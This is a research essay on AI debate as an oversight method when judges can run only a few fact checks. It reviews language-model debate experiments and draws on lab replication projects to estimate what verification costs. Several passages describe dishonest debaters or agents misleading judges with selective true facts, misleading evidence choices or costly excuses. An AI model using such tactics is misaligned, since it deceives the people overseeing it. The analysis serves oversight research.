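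If a claim can't be tested, the chance of an audit is zero, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. Christiano's original wagers can still settle a bet on such a claim, because a judge can always listen to the arguments and form an opinion, but this doesn't show whether the opinion is right. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* relies on rejecting proposals that nobody can verify, including those from honest claimants who can't supply a test.

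If a claim can only be tested later, the parties can bet on it now and settle after the test. For example, a developer could deposit money to back a claim about a drug's effect over ten years and get it back if the effect appears. The deposit has to cover the full penalty because the developer may no longer exist in ten years. Even with the bet, the judge has to decide about the drug before the result comes in.

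## Language-model debates with a limited number of fact checks

The guarantees in earlier sections assume that the judge tests the right claim and interprets the result correctly, but a real judge can fail at both. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from debates in which language models play every part, including the judge. These debates replace physical tests with simulated fact checks, which another model answers from a written text. The checks are nearly free and take seconds, so these experiments can show how a judge handles a few results, but not what happens in a laboratory.

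### Three invented worlds

The 2026 experiment mentioned earlier found that limited verification can hurt debate oversight. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, then prepared 106 questions about them. Each question required combining several facts and came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact. The blockade strengthened it, because the Compact had to learn to smelt iron.

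Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question, one defending the correct answer and the other the wrong one. Both could read the description, and each made three statements per debate. The experimenter ran three debates per question, or 318 in all. The judge saw only the transcript and was either another copy of Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

Before deciding, the judge could ask a limited number of questions about claims in the debate. Another copy of the 70B model, which could read the description, acted as the oracle. It was told to answer "yes" if the description supported the claim, "no" if the description contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

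| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates only) | not run |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five queries than with none.

### False alarms and irrelevant facts

The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without queries and wrong with them, and found two main causes.

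Sometimes the judge checked a claim by the honest debater that was true, or nearly true, and the oracle rejected it. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty in iron without dispute. The text says that the Directorate paid, but not whether anyone disputed it. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which damaged the honest debater's case. Errors like this caused about 60% of the 70B judge's reversals.

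A judge can make the same mistake with a laboratory result, if an assay is too insensitive to detect an effect and the judge reads the missing signal as proof that there is no effect. Language models seem prone to this kind of overstatement. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that models checking claims under-use verdicts such as "not enough information", even when their instructions allow those verdicts.

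The 8B judge more often asked about something true but irrelevant. The oracle confirmed an accurate statement by the dishonest debater, and the judge concluded that this debater had the better argument. This caused about 80% of its reversals. For example, the judge might ask whether the blockade cut off the Compact's tin. A "yes" could be accurate, but we would expect it whichever answer was correct. As in feature debate, a dishonest party can mislead a judge with well-chosen true facts, and here the judge used its queries to confirm them.

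These are old, fairly weak models, but stronger ones also accept wrong results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search, a code runner or a second model to consult, and altered the results to be plausible but wrong. On questions that the models could answer correctly without tools, they replaced the right answer with the altered result 56% of the time for searches and 34% for code runs. In a smaller test with searches, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, gave up correct answers in 33–40% of cases. Telling models to verify tool results reduced the problem.

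Irrelevant material can also reduce accuracy. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that two models answered 32% and 45% of a set of questions correctly with no supporting text, but about 20% when given irrelevant text.

In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people became more confident in an AI system's answers after doing their own online research, even when the answers were wrong.

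### Which differences exceed chance

The 70B judge's percentages correspond to 6, 28, 30 and 17 wrong verdicts out of 318. If all the debates were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as either of those at one and two queries about once in 10,000 times or less, and a gap as large as the one at five queries about once in 50 times.

But three debates about the same question are likely to have the same outcome. If they always did, the sample would effectively be only 106 debates. Chance would then produce gaps as large as those at one and two queries a few times in a hundred, and could easily produce the gap at five. So one or two queries probably did hurt this judge's performance, but it isn't clear that five did, or that five were better than two.

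The evidence for the 8B judge is weaker. It gave 59, 68, 83 and 73 wrong verdicts, and only the increase at two queries is notable. If the debates were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 45. It could easily be chance, though, because it is the largest of three comparisons and the questions repeat. Both judges saw the same transcripts at every budget, so comparing verdicts debate by debate would be a more sensitive test than comparing these totals.

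The perfect score at 20 queries is weak evidence that the queries helped, because a judge with the 1.9% error rate seen without queries would judge all 39 debates correctly about 48% of the time.

I think the biggest limitation is that the 70B judge did so well without queries. It picked the honest debater in 312 of 318 debates with no prior information about the invented worlds, so queries could correct at most six verdicts but could spoil 312. The dishonest debaters evidently argued badly enough for the judge to detect them. When both sides are equally convincing, the judge starts at 50% accuracy, and even an unreliable fact check on the right claim should help.

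The 70B judge was also the same model as the debaters, so only the 8B results involve a judge weaker than the debaters. Results for one judge may not carry over to another. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. None of these judges could run fact checks.

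A proposed follow-up to the invented-worlds experiment would use stronger models and a better oracle. Its proposers accept that the failures may be artefacts of the original design.

### A bad judge or a bad protocol

A free extra query can't make an ideal judge do worse on average, provided the judge knows how reliable the answer is. The judge can always ignore the answer and give the verdict it would have given without it.

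Suppose a judge is right 98% of the time without queries, as the 70B judge was, and can ask the oracle about the claim that decides the debate. If the oracle is wrong 10% of the time (an illustrative figure), a judge that always accepts its answer will also be wrong 10% of the time, five times as often as without queries.

An ideal judge starts with odds of 49 to 1 in favour of the side it believes. A query answer against that side is nine times as likely if the side is wrong as if it is right, so the odds fall to about 5 to 1. The judge should still keep its verdict, so a single query doesn't change its error rate. If two independent queries both go against that side, the odds fall to 49 to 81, and the judge should switch. With two queries, its overall error rate drops from 2% to about 1.4%.

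This reasoning also requires that the debaters behave the same way however many checks the judge is allowed. In the persuasion models discussed earlier, easier checking can lead a party to reveal less. That can't explain the results here, because the debates were over before the judge asked anything. The damage must come from how the judge chose and interpreted its checks, and from its trusting the oracle's answers more than it should have.

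The protocol still made the judge's job harder than necessary by having the judge choose what to check, even though it knew less than anyone else involved. In cross-examination, an opponent who knows the answer makes that choice. Letting the honest debater pick the query might have avoided many of the irrelevant checks, but the dishonest debater would presumably get to pick one too. Nobody has tried letting the debaters choose.

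A newer image experiment makes it easier to tell the judge's faults from the protocol's. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, an update of Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the judge sees only 4 of an image's 36 squares. With four random squares, it names the digit correctly 61% of the time. With the same budget, a helper that knows the answer can raise this to 99% by choosing which squares the judge sees.

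But an AI agent whose goal is to win can choose squares that mislead the judge. A single agent could exploit a judge that had learned only from random squares. Across six sets of images, the agent's answers became less accurate by 3 to 23 percentage points as it got better at choosing squares. Adding an opponent that chose half the squares prevented most of this loss. When the judge instead trained on squares that the agents had chosen, adding an opponent no longer helped. On handwritten digits, the single agent and the best debates each gave the right answer about 94% of the time.

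Much of the benefit of debate in this experiment therefore came from protecting a naive judge. That protection may still be useful, since a human judge can't train on a million debates. However, the squares in this experiment are always accurate, and the result might differ for evidence that can be false.

### A critique as a pointer

A judge that doesn't know what to check can get the idea from a critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) tested whether judges use criticism this way. In their debates, one model, the proposer, writes a program or solves a puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, then says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge, which sees the whole problem and the answer, decides whether the answer is right. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

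Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. They also read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done some of their own checking.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
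|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

(Each range covers debates or consultancies with and without further speeches. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the third gain shrank to 7.3 points.)

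In the last two pairings, the judge checked much less after a critic had spoken. It summarised the critic's opinion as testimony instead of treating it as a claim to verify. These critics were also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the study can't show which problem mattered more.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a companion post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree (a branching network) with n nodes whose branch sizes added up to a given total s. The program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge went through the problem's sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave an input on which the program would fail. The input asked for three nodes and a total of 3, which is impossible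 because the minimum for three nodes is 5. The judge worked through that input and changed its verdict.

In the failure, the critic pointed out that a program gave correct results for every n from 1 upwards but not for n = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0, which the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. Running the program once with n = 0, the input the critic had identified, would have settled the matter.

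Even the successful judges may have checked very little. In a June 2026 rewrite of the post, Elasky and colleagues report that the stronger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how often it labelled answers correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably explain some of that gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly just agree with the critic, despite instructions to solve the problem themselves. The same judge's verdicts on code nearly always included some checking, so a model can apparently go through the steps of a check and still agree with whatever it has just read.

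Rubber-stamping the critic's verdict works well as long as the critic is honest and better informed than the judge. The critic in this study was free to agree with the proposer, and nobody assigned it a false position. One commenter called the set-up a scaffolded grader rather than an adversarial debate. If a dishonest critic objected to a correct program, a judge that trusts critics would reject it. The judge could avoid this error by running the input that the critic claimed would fail.

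The size of the gains also depends on what debate is compared with. The June version adds mathematics problems and finds that debate beats consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in plain accuracy. For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but a judge that saw only the answer and no speeches scored 0.750.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further replies hardly changed any verdicts. If a judge can run only a few tests, one objection followed by one test may be enough. Further replies could matter more in training, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round of rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker.

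*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also separates objections from checks, with one step proposing possible errors in a solution and another validating them. Applying this to an existing debate method raised the share of wrong solutions caught from 71% with a vote to 81%, with the threshold set so that no correct solution was rejected.

### More tool calls for a single checker

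No later debate experiment appears to have varied the number of code runs or tool calls the judge is allowed. In the closest recent work, a single model uses tools to check answers, and there are no debaters.

*AgentV-RL* (2026) compares a checker that can't run code with one that can make up to three Python calls per mathematics problem. The calls improved accuracy, although a structured checking procedure had already produced a substantial gain without them. The checker made an average of 1.60 calls when its verdict was correct and 1.34 when it was incorrect. That difference doesn't establish that more calls would have corrected the errors, because some problems may suit Python better.

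More lookups aren't always worth the cost. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check whether citations are genuine. Versions that could make up to five lookups cost two to five times as much as versions with none, but weren't proportionally more accurate.

What the checker looks up seems to matter more. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a checker that fetched only the evidence relevant to each requirement scored 0.03 higher than its strongest rival on a scale from 0 to 1, at about 20% lower cost. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge shown the most relevant 11% of a source caught 98% as many errors as one shown all of it. The main danger in a debate is that someone will steer the checker towards the wrong evidence, and nobody in these experiments was trying to do that.

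The judge also has to use the result properly. *ProofPatch* (2026) asked a language-model judge whether mathematical statements written in Lean, a proof-checking language, matched their English originals. Adding machine-checked evidence to the judge's instructions barely changed its accuracy, which was 84.5% without the evidence and 84.0% with it. Letting the evidence overrule the judge automatically changed only seven of nearly 1,500 verdicts, five of them for the better. The other two counted as mistakes only because the reference labels accepted statements that are false when n = 0.

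An automatic veto suits a proof checker, which practically never errs, but not a single run of a noisy assay.

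## What laboratory replications cost and how often they can be done

The laboratory examples have assumed that somebody will repeat any assay for 1,000 dollars. Projects that try to repeat published experiments show how realistic that assumption is, because each attempt resembles a judge's query. One of the best documented is the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020. Its first replications were the ones whose results cancer researchers had predicted far too optimistically.

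### Fifty experiments out of 193

The organisers chose 53 widely cited and read papers published between 2010 and 2012. They picked 193 experiments from these papers, favouring those that supported a paper's main conclusions and that the project could afford. They wrote a protocol for each replication, and the journal eLife had experts review it before laboratory work began. Companies and university facilities then ran the experiments.

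The project completed only 50 of its planned experiments. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why, stage by stage.

| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Selected | 193 |
| Still in the project after contact with the original authors | 110 |
| Protocol submitted for review | 97 |
| Protocol accepted | 87 |
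| Laboratory work started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

Most of the experiments that were dropped were dropped before laboratory work began. None of the papers described an experiment fully enough for the team to repeat it without asking questions. The original authors were extremely helpful for 26% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or never replied. The team also asked for the original data but received none for 68% of the experiments.

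For 136 experiments, the team needed a cell line, a strain of mice or some other key material that it couldn't buy or get from a public collection. The original researchers offered to share at least some of what was needed for 94 of these. One group agreed to send a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), but the legal agreement was still unfinished more than a year later, so the team made the plasmid itself. Finding a laboratory to do the work was easier, since getting a quote took six days on average.

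About two thirds of the experiments that were started needed changes to the reviewed protocol, and the team made all the necessary changes in only 41% of those. One replication required an added gene to be active in at least 80% of a batch of cancer cells. The team tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and gave up as the costs rose. The original paper's claim about how tumours grow blood vessels therefore remained untested.

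The 26% figure is a better guide to how often someone who orders a test on a fixed budget gets a result than to what share of claims in cancer biology is testable. The team dropped some workable experiments to save money for others that were further along, and a judge who badly needed one answer could have spent more on it.

### The price and the wait

The organisers budgeted 25,000 dollars per paper. Errington and colleagues report that the average estimate had risen to 35,750 dollars by the start of protocol review and 42,017 dollars by the start of data collection. The final average cost was 52,574 dollars. A judge may therefore have to commit to a query without knowing how much it will cost.

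The project spent $1,524,640 on replication experiments, or about $30,500 for each one completed. The paper's main text gives about $53,000 "per experiment", but that is the total divided by the 29 papers with accepted protocols. My figure includes money spent on experiments that were never finished, but leaves out administration and donated reagents.

At that price, the judge with 5,000 dollars couldn't buy a single test. The 16 tests that gave a 99% chance of catching a lie among 66 claimed positives would cost about 488,000 dollars. But these experiments were bigger than single assays, since the 50 experiments measured 158 effects, at about 9,650 dollars per effect.

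The whole process took an average of 197 weeks per paper, nearly four years. Designing the replication took 30 weeks, reviewing the protocol 19, and preparing for the work 12. The experiments themselves took 90 weeks, and analysis, writing and a final review took another 46. Over its lifetime, the project finished six or seven experiments a year.

### Seven ways to score a repeat

A judge who has paid for a repeat still has to decide whether it agrees with the original. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) used seven criteria to decide this. The table shows how many effects met each one, with separate counts for positive effects, where the original paper reported a difference, and null effects, where it reported none.

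| Criterion | Positive effects | Null effects |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 79% | – |
| Statistically significant in the same direction (for null effects, not significant) | 43% | 73% |
| Original size within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 18% | 73% |
| Replication's size within the original's 95% confidence interval | 43% | 80% |
| Replication's size within the range predicted from the original | 58% | 80% |
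| Replication at least as large as the original | 3% | – |
| Significant when both sets of data are combined (for null effects, not significant) | 62% | 67% |

(The table covers only effects that the original papers reported as numbers. There were about 100 positive ones and 15 null ones.)

Unless the judge chooses a criterion before the test, the parties can argue about the verdict after seeing the result. A claimant would favor the first criterion, which pure noise passes half the time, while an opponent would favor the sixth, which a perfectly accurate original result would fail half the time.

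A dishonest claimant could also exploit the fifth criterion. Errington and colleagues point out that the less certain the original finding, the harder it is for a replication to contradict it. A claimant could therefore protect a false result by measuring it on very few mice, which would make the predicted range so wide that almost any repeat would fall inside it.

Most of the replications found much weaker effects than the original experiments had. The median positive effect fell by 85%, from 2.96 standard deviations to 0.43. A simple comparison of two groups needs about four samples per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.96 standard deviations, but about 86 per group for an effect of 0.43. A laboratory that chooses its sample size based on the effect the claimant reported may therefore miss a real but smaller effect, and a repeat large enough to detect it could cost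 many times more.

### Three laboratories for each experiment

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which released its first results in 2025, chose simpler tests. It drew its experiments from a random sample of Brazilian papers and used only three methods: a chemical test of whether cells are alive, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze test of anxiety in rats and mice. Each experiment had to use materials anyone could buy and cost no more than about $1,300 to repeat.

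The organisers chose 60 experiments and assigned each to three laboratories, for a planned total of 180 replications. The laboratories didn't know the original results. They received the methods described in the original paper and filled in the gaps without help from the original authors. They completed 143 replications, covering 56 of the 60 experiments.

In *Reproducibility*, an eLife interview, members of the coordinating team put the total budget at around $208,000, or about $1,450 per completed replication. This is close to the price assumed in the earlier examples. The real cost may be higher if universities were already paying the researchers' salaries.

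| | Cancer project | Brazilian project |
|---|---|---|
| Tests completed, out of those planned | 50 of 193 (26%) | 143 of 180 (79%) |
| Cost per completed test | about 30,500 dollars | about 1,450 dollars |
| Positive results confirmed (significant, same direction) | 43% of effects | 20% of experiments |

A committee that couldn't see the results reviewed how each laboratory had carried out its experiment and rejected 53 of the 143 completed replications as unusable. Common reasons were departures from the protocol, too few samples, and treating repeated measurements of one batch of cells as independent. Counting only the 90 valid replications, the price rises to about 2,300 dollars each. The laboratories accepted 77% of the rejections and disputed the rest, even though no money was at stake.

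The team first reported a replication rate of 15–45%, depending on the criterion. It later found mistakes in how it had compiled the data, corrected 26 replications, and now reports a range of 20–44%. An error rate for a laboratory test should therefore include mistakes in copying and processing its results.

Several laboratories repeated the same experiment, and the original results typically differed more from the replications than the replications did from each other. If two laboratories' replications differed by a factor of 1.5, for example, the original result would differ from either by a factor of about 1.8, going by the project's median. This suggests a problem with the original papers, such as selective reporting. But the replicating laboratories also disagreed substantially, even though they had no reason to prefer any particular answer. Their measurements were also more scattered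 than the original ones, especially for gene activity, so some replications had less chance of detecting a real effect than the organisers had planned.

### Repeating social science and rerunning code

Claims about people were somewhat easier to confirm. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. The replications found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 55% of the claims. The success rate again depended heavily on the criterion, ranging from 29% to 75% across thirteen measures.

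Running somebody's code should be the cheapest and most reliable kind of test. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce the calculations in 64 recent psychology articles. Starting from the articles' final datasets, the teams fully reproduced 58% of the results and partly reproduced another 33%. Starting from the raw data, they fully reproduced only 28% and failed altogether on 37%.

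The difficulty was in reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data and decided which participants to exclude. A similar problem could arise in debates that end with a run of code. A dishonest claimant could tamper with a dataset, then hand over a program that works perfectly on it. The judge's test would confirm the calculation without revealing the tampering.

### What a failed repeat leaves open

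These replication rates combine errors in the claims with errors in the tests, so they can't be used as the error rate of either. Errington and colleagues calculate that about 87% of the positive effects should have reached significance again if the original cancer results had been accurate, but only 43% did.

One explanation for the 43% success rate is that the tests worked as planned and about half the claims were false. If 48% of the claims were true, we would expect about 42% of the replications to succeed because the effect was real (0.48 × 87%) and about 1% to succeed by luck (0.52 × 2.5%), for a total of 43%. Another explanation is that every claim was true but the tests missed 57% of the effects. The success rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the truth is probably somewhere in between.

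An honest defender would fail 13% of tests under the first explanation and 57% under the second. In the second case, taking the majority result of several repeats would make a wrong verdict more likely, because each test is wrong more than half the time. The judge would instead have to pool the measurements from all the repeats into one larger experiment.

In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine used to decide which treatments should go on to clinical trials. The replications suggest that the machine lets through many findings that don't hold up. Kane and Kimmelman consider it an open question how well it performs on real effects, including how often it rejects them.

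A repeat can also fail when both experiments were done properly, because no two are identical. The suppliers, the season and the batch of cells all differ, and an experiment counts as a repeat only if everyone agrees that such differences don't matter. Nosek and Errington (2017) observe in *Making sense of replications* that it is hard to say what repeating a method means or what counts as the same result.

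This gives the losing party an obvious objection, that the laboratory did a different experiment. Something similar happened in the cancer project, though nobody planned it. The team wanted to repeat a study of drugs for Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, but couldn't get all the same cell lines. Reviewers approved the substitutes before the experiment. When the replication didn't find a significant effect, the reviewers suggested that the different cell lines might be responsible. They also questioned the timing of one step, although it was the same as in the original. They wanted the team to call the result "inconclusive", and the team refused.

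The reviewers could have been right. Errington and colleagues accept that the cell lines might explain the difference, but say that someone would have to test this. That is a problem for a judge who can run only a few experiments. A debater can think of a new excuse in seconds, but checking each one takes another experiment, so five plausible excuses would use up a budget of five experiments.

Some evidence suggests that failed replications are often wrongly blamed on poor methods. After critics made this complaint about replications in psychology, other researchers had experts and the original authors review improved protocols, then reran the experiments. The findings didn't replicate any better. This may not carry over to biology, though, because psychology experiments are less delicate than growing tumours in mice.

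The judge could require both debaters to approve the protocol and state any objections before the test. I think this is the most useful lesson of the cancer project, but the Brazilian project suggests that enforcing such a rule strictly would be unfair. The Brazilian laboratories had to set standards in advance for a valid experiment, and they often set them too high and then broke them. Some faults became clear only after the results arrived. The coordinating team now says it would allow a pilot experiment before fixing the protocol.

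A judge could adopt that advice and also require a debater that objects after seeing the result to pay for the follow-up test, with a refund only if the objection turns out to be right. This would discourage debaters from making excuses they don't believe, but, like wagers, it would favour whichever side has more money.

A successful repeat isn't conclusive either, since the original and every replication may share a flaw in the design, as Errington and colleagues note.

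### Which tests robots could speed up

Automated laboratories, in which robots handle the samples and an AI system may choose the next experiment, could change some of these prices. They should help most with tests like the Brazilian project's cell and gene measurements, whose small, repetitive steps a machine can carry out on many samples at once. A robot should also follow a protocol more consistently than a person, but a fault in the robot may affect every repeat in that laboratory.

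In the cancer project, the average paper would still have needed 107 weeks even if the laboratory phase had taken no time. AI systems could probably shorten the writing and much of the planning, but they couldn't have made the original authors reply or a university sign an agreement about a plasmid. In Brazil, late deliveries of reagents were among the laboratories' biggest difficulties, and an automated laboratory would also have to wait for reagents.

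Animal studies also depend on biological processes that can't be sped up. In one of the cancer replications, the mice had to reach a certain stage of disease before they could receive the drug. The signal that was supposed to mark that stage never appeared in the first attempt, so the team had to select different cells and run a pilot study to work out the timing. Long-term safety is even harder to test, because measuring a ten-year effect directly requires a study of that length.

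In the cancer project, the animal experiments were slower and also less conclusive. Only 12% of positive effects in animals were significant again in the same direction, compared with 54% of positive effects in the other experiments. Errington and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the animal effects being smaller to begin with.

If automation makes only some queries cheap, a judge will be tempted to run those. For example, a developer whose compound works well on cells but harms animals would prefer that the judge spend the whole budget on cell experiments.

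### A claimant with something to hide

As far as we know, the scientists in these projects weren't trying to deceive anyone. Some may have worried about their reputations, but most had little to gain from blocking a replication. A company with a drug to sell, or an AI system trained to win debates, could have a much stronger incentive.

The cancer project shows how much such a party could obstruct replication. The original authors didn't offer any key material for 42 of the 193 experiments, or 22%. If they had all refused to share, 136 experiments, or 70%, would have gone without key material from the authors, though the team might have been able to remake some of it. Every experiment also needed some clarification, so authors could have obstructed all of them by not answering questions. In the table with 66 claimed positives, if just 26% are untestable, no budget is enough to expose a dishonest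 developer's false conclusion.

The Brazilian project avoided relying on the original authors by choosing experiments that used only commercially available materials and letting the laboratories fill in missing details. Unobtainable materials stopped only about 5% of its planned replications. A judge could similarly give little weight to results that depend on something only the claimant owns. But when a laboratory fills in details itself, the claimant can more easily say that the laboratory did the wrong experiment.

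Alternatively, the judge could refuse to open the debate until the claimant has deposited its materials, raw data and full protocol with an independent party. Public collections for cells, plasmids and mice already exist, and the cancer team put its remade plasmid in one. A deposit can't prove that the protocol is complete, but an independent laboratory could try the protocol before the debate begins.

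Punishing unhelpfulness would be riskier. When the team asked one group for details of a method, the group replied that "a standard procedure was used". A dishonest developer could send the same reply, and the judge couldn't tell the difference. Among the experiments the project completed, those whose authors had shared materials weren't consistently more likely to replicate. A rule that treated unhelpful authors' claims as false would have rejected about a third of the 193 experiments, probably including many by honest scientists who had moved on to other work.
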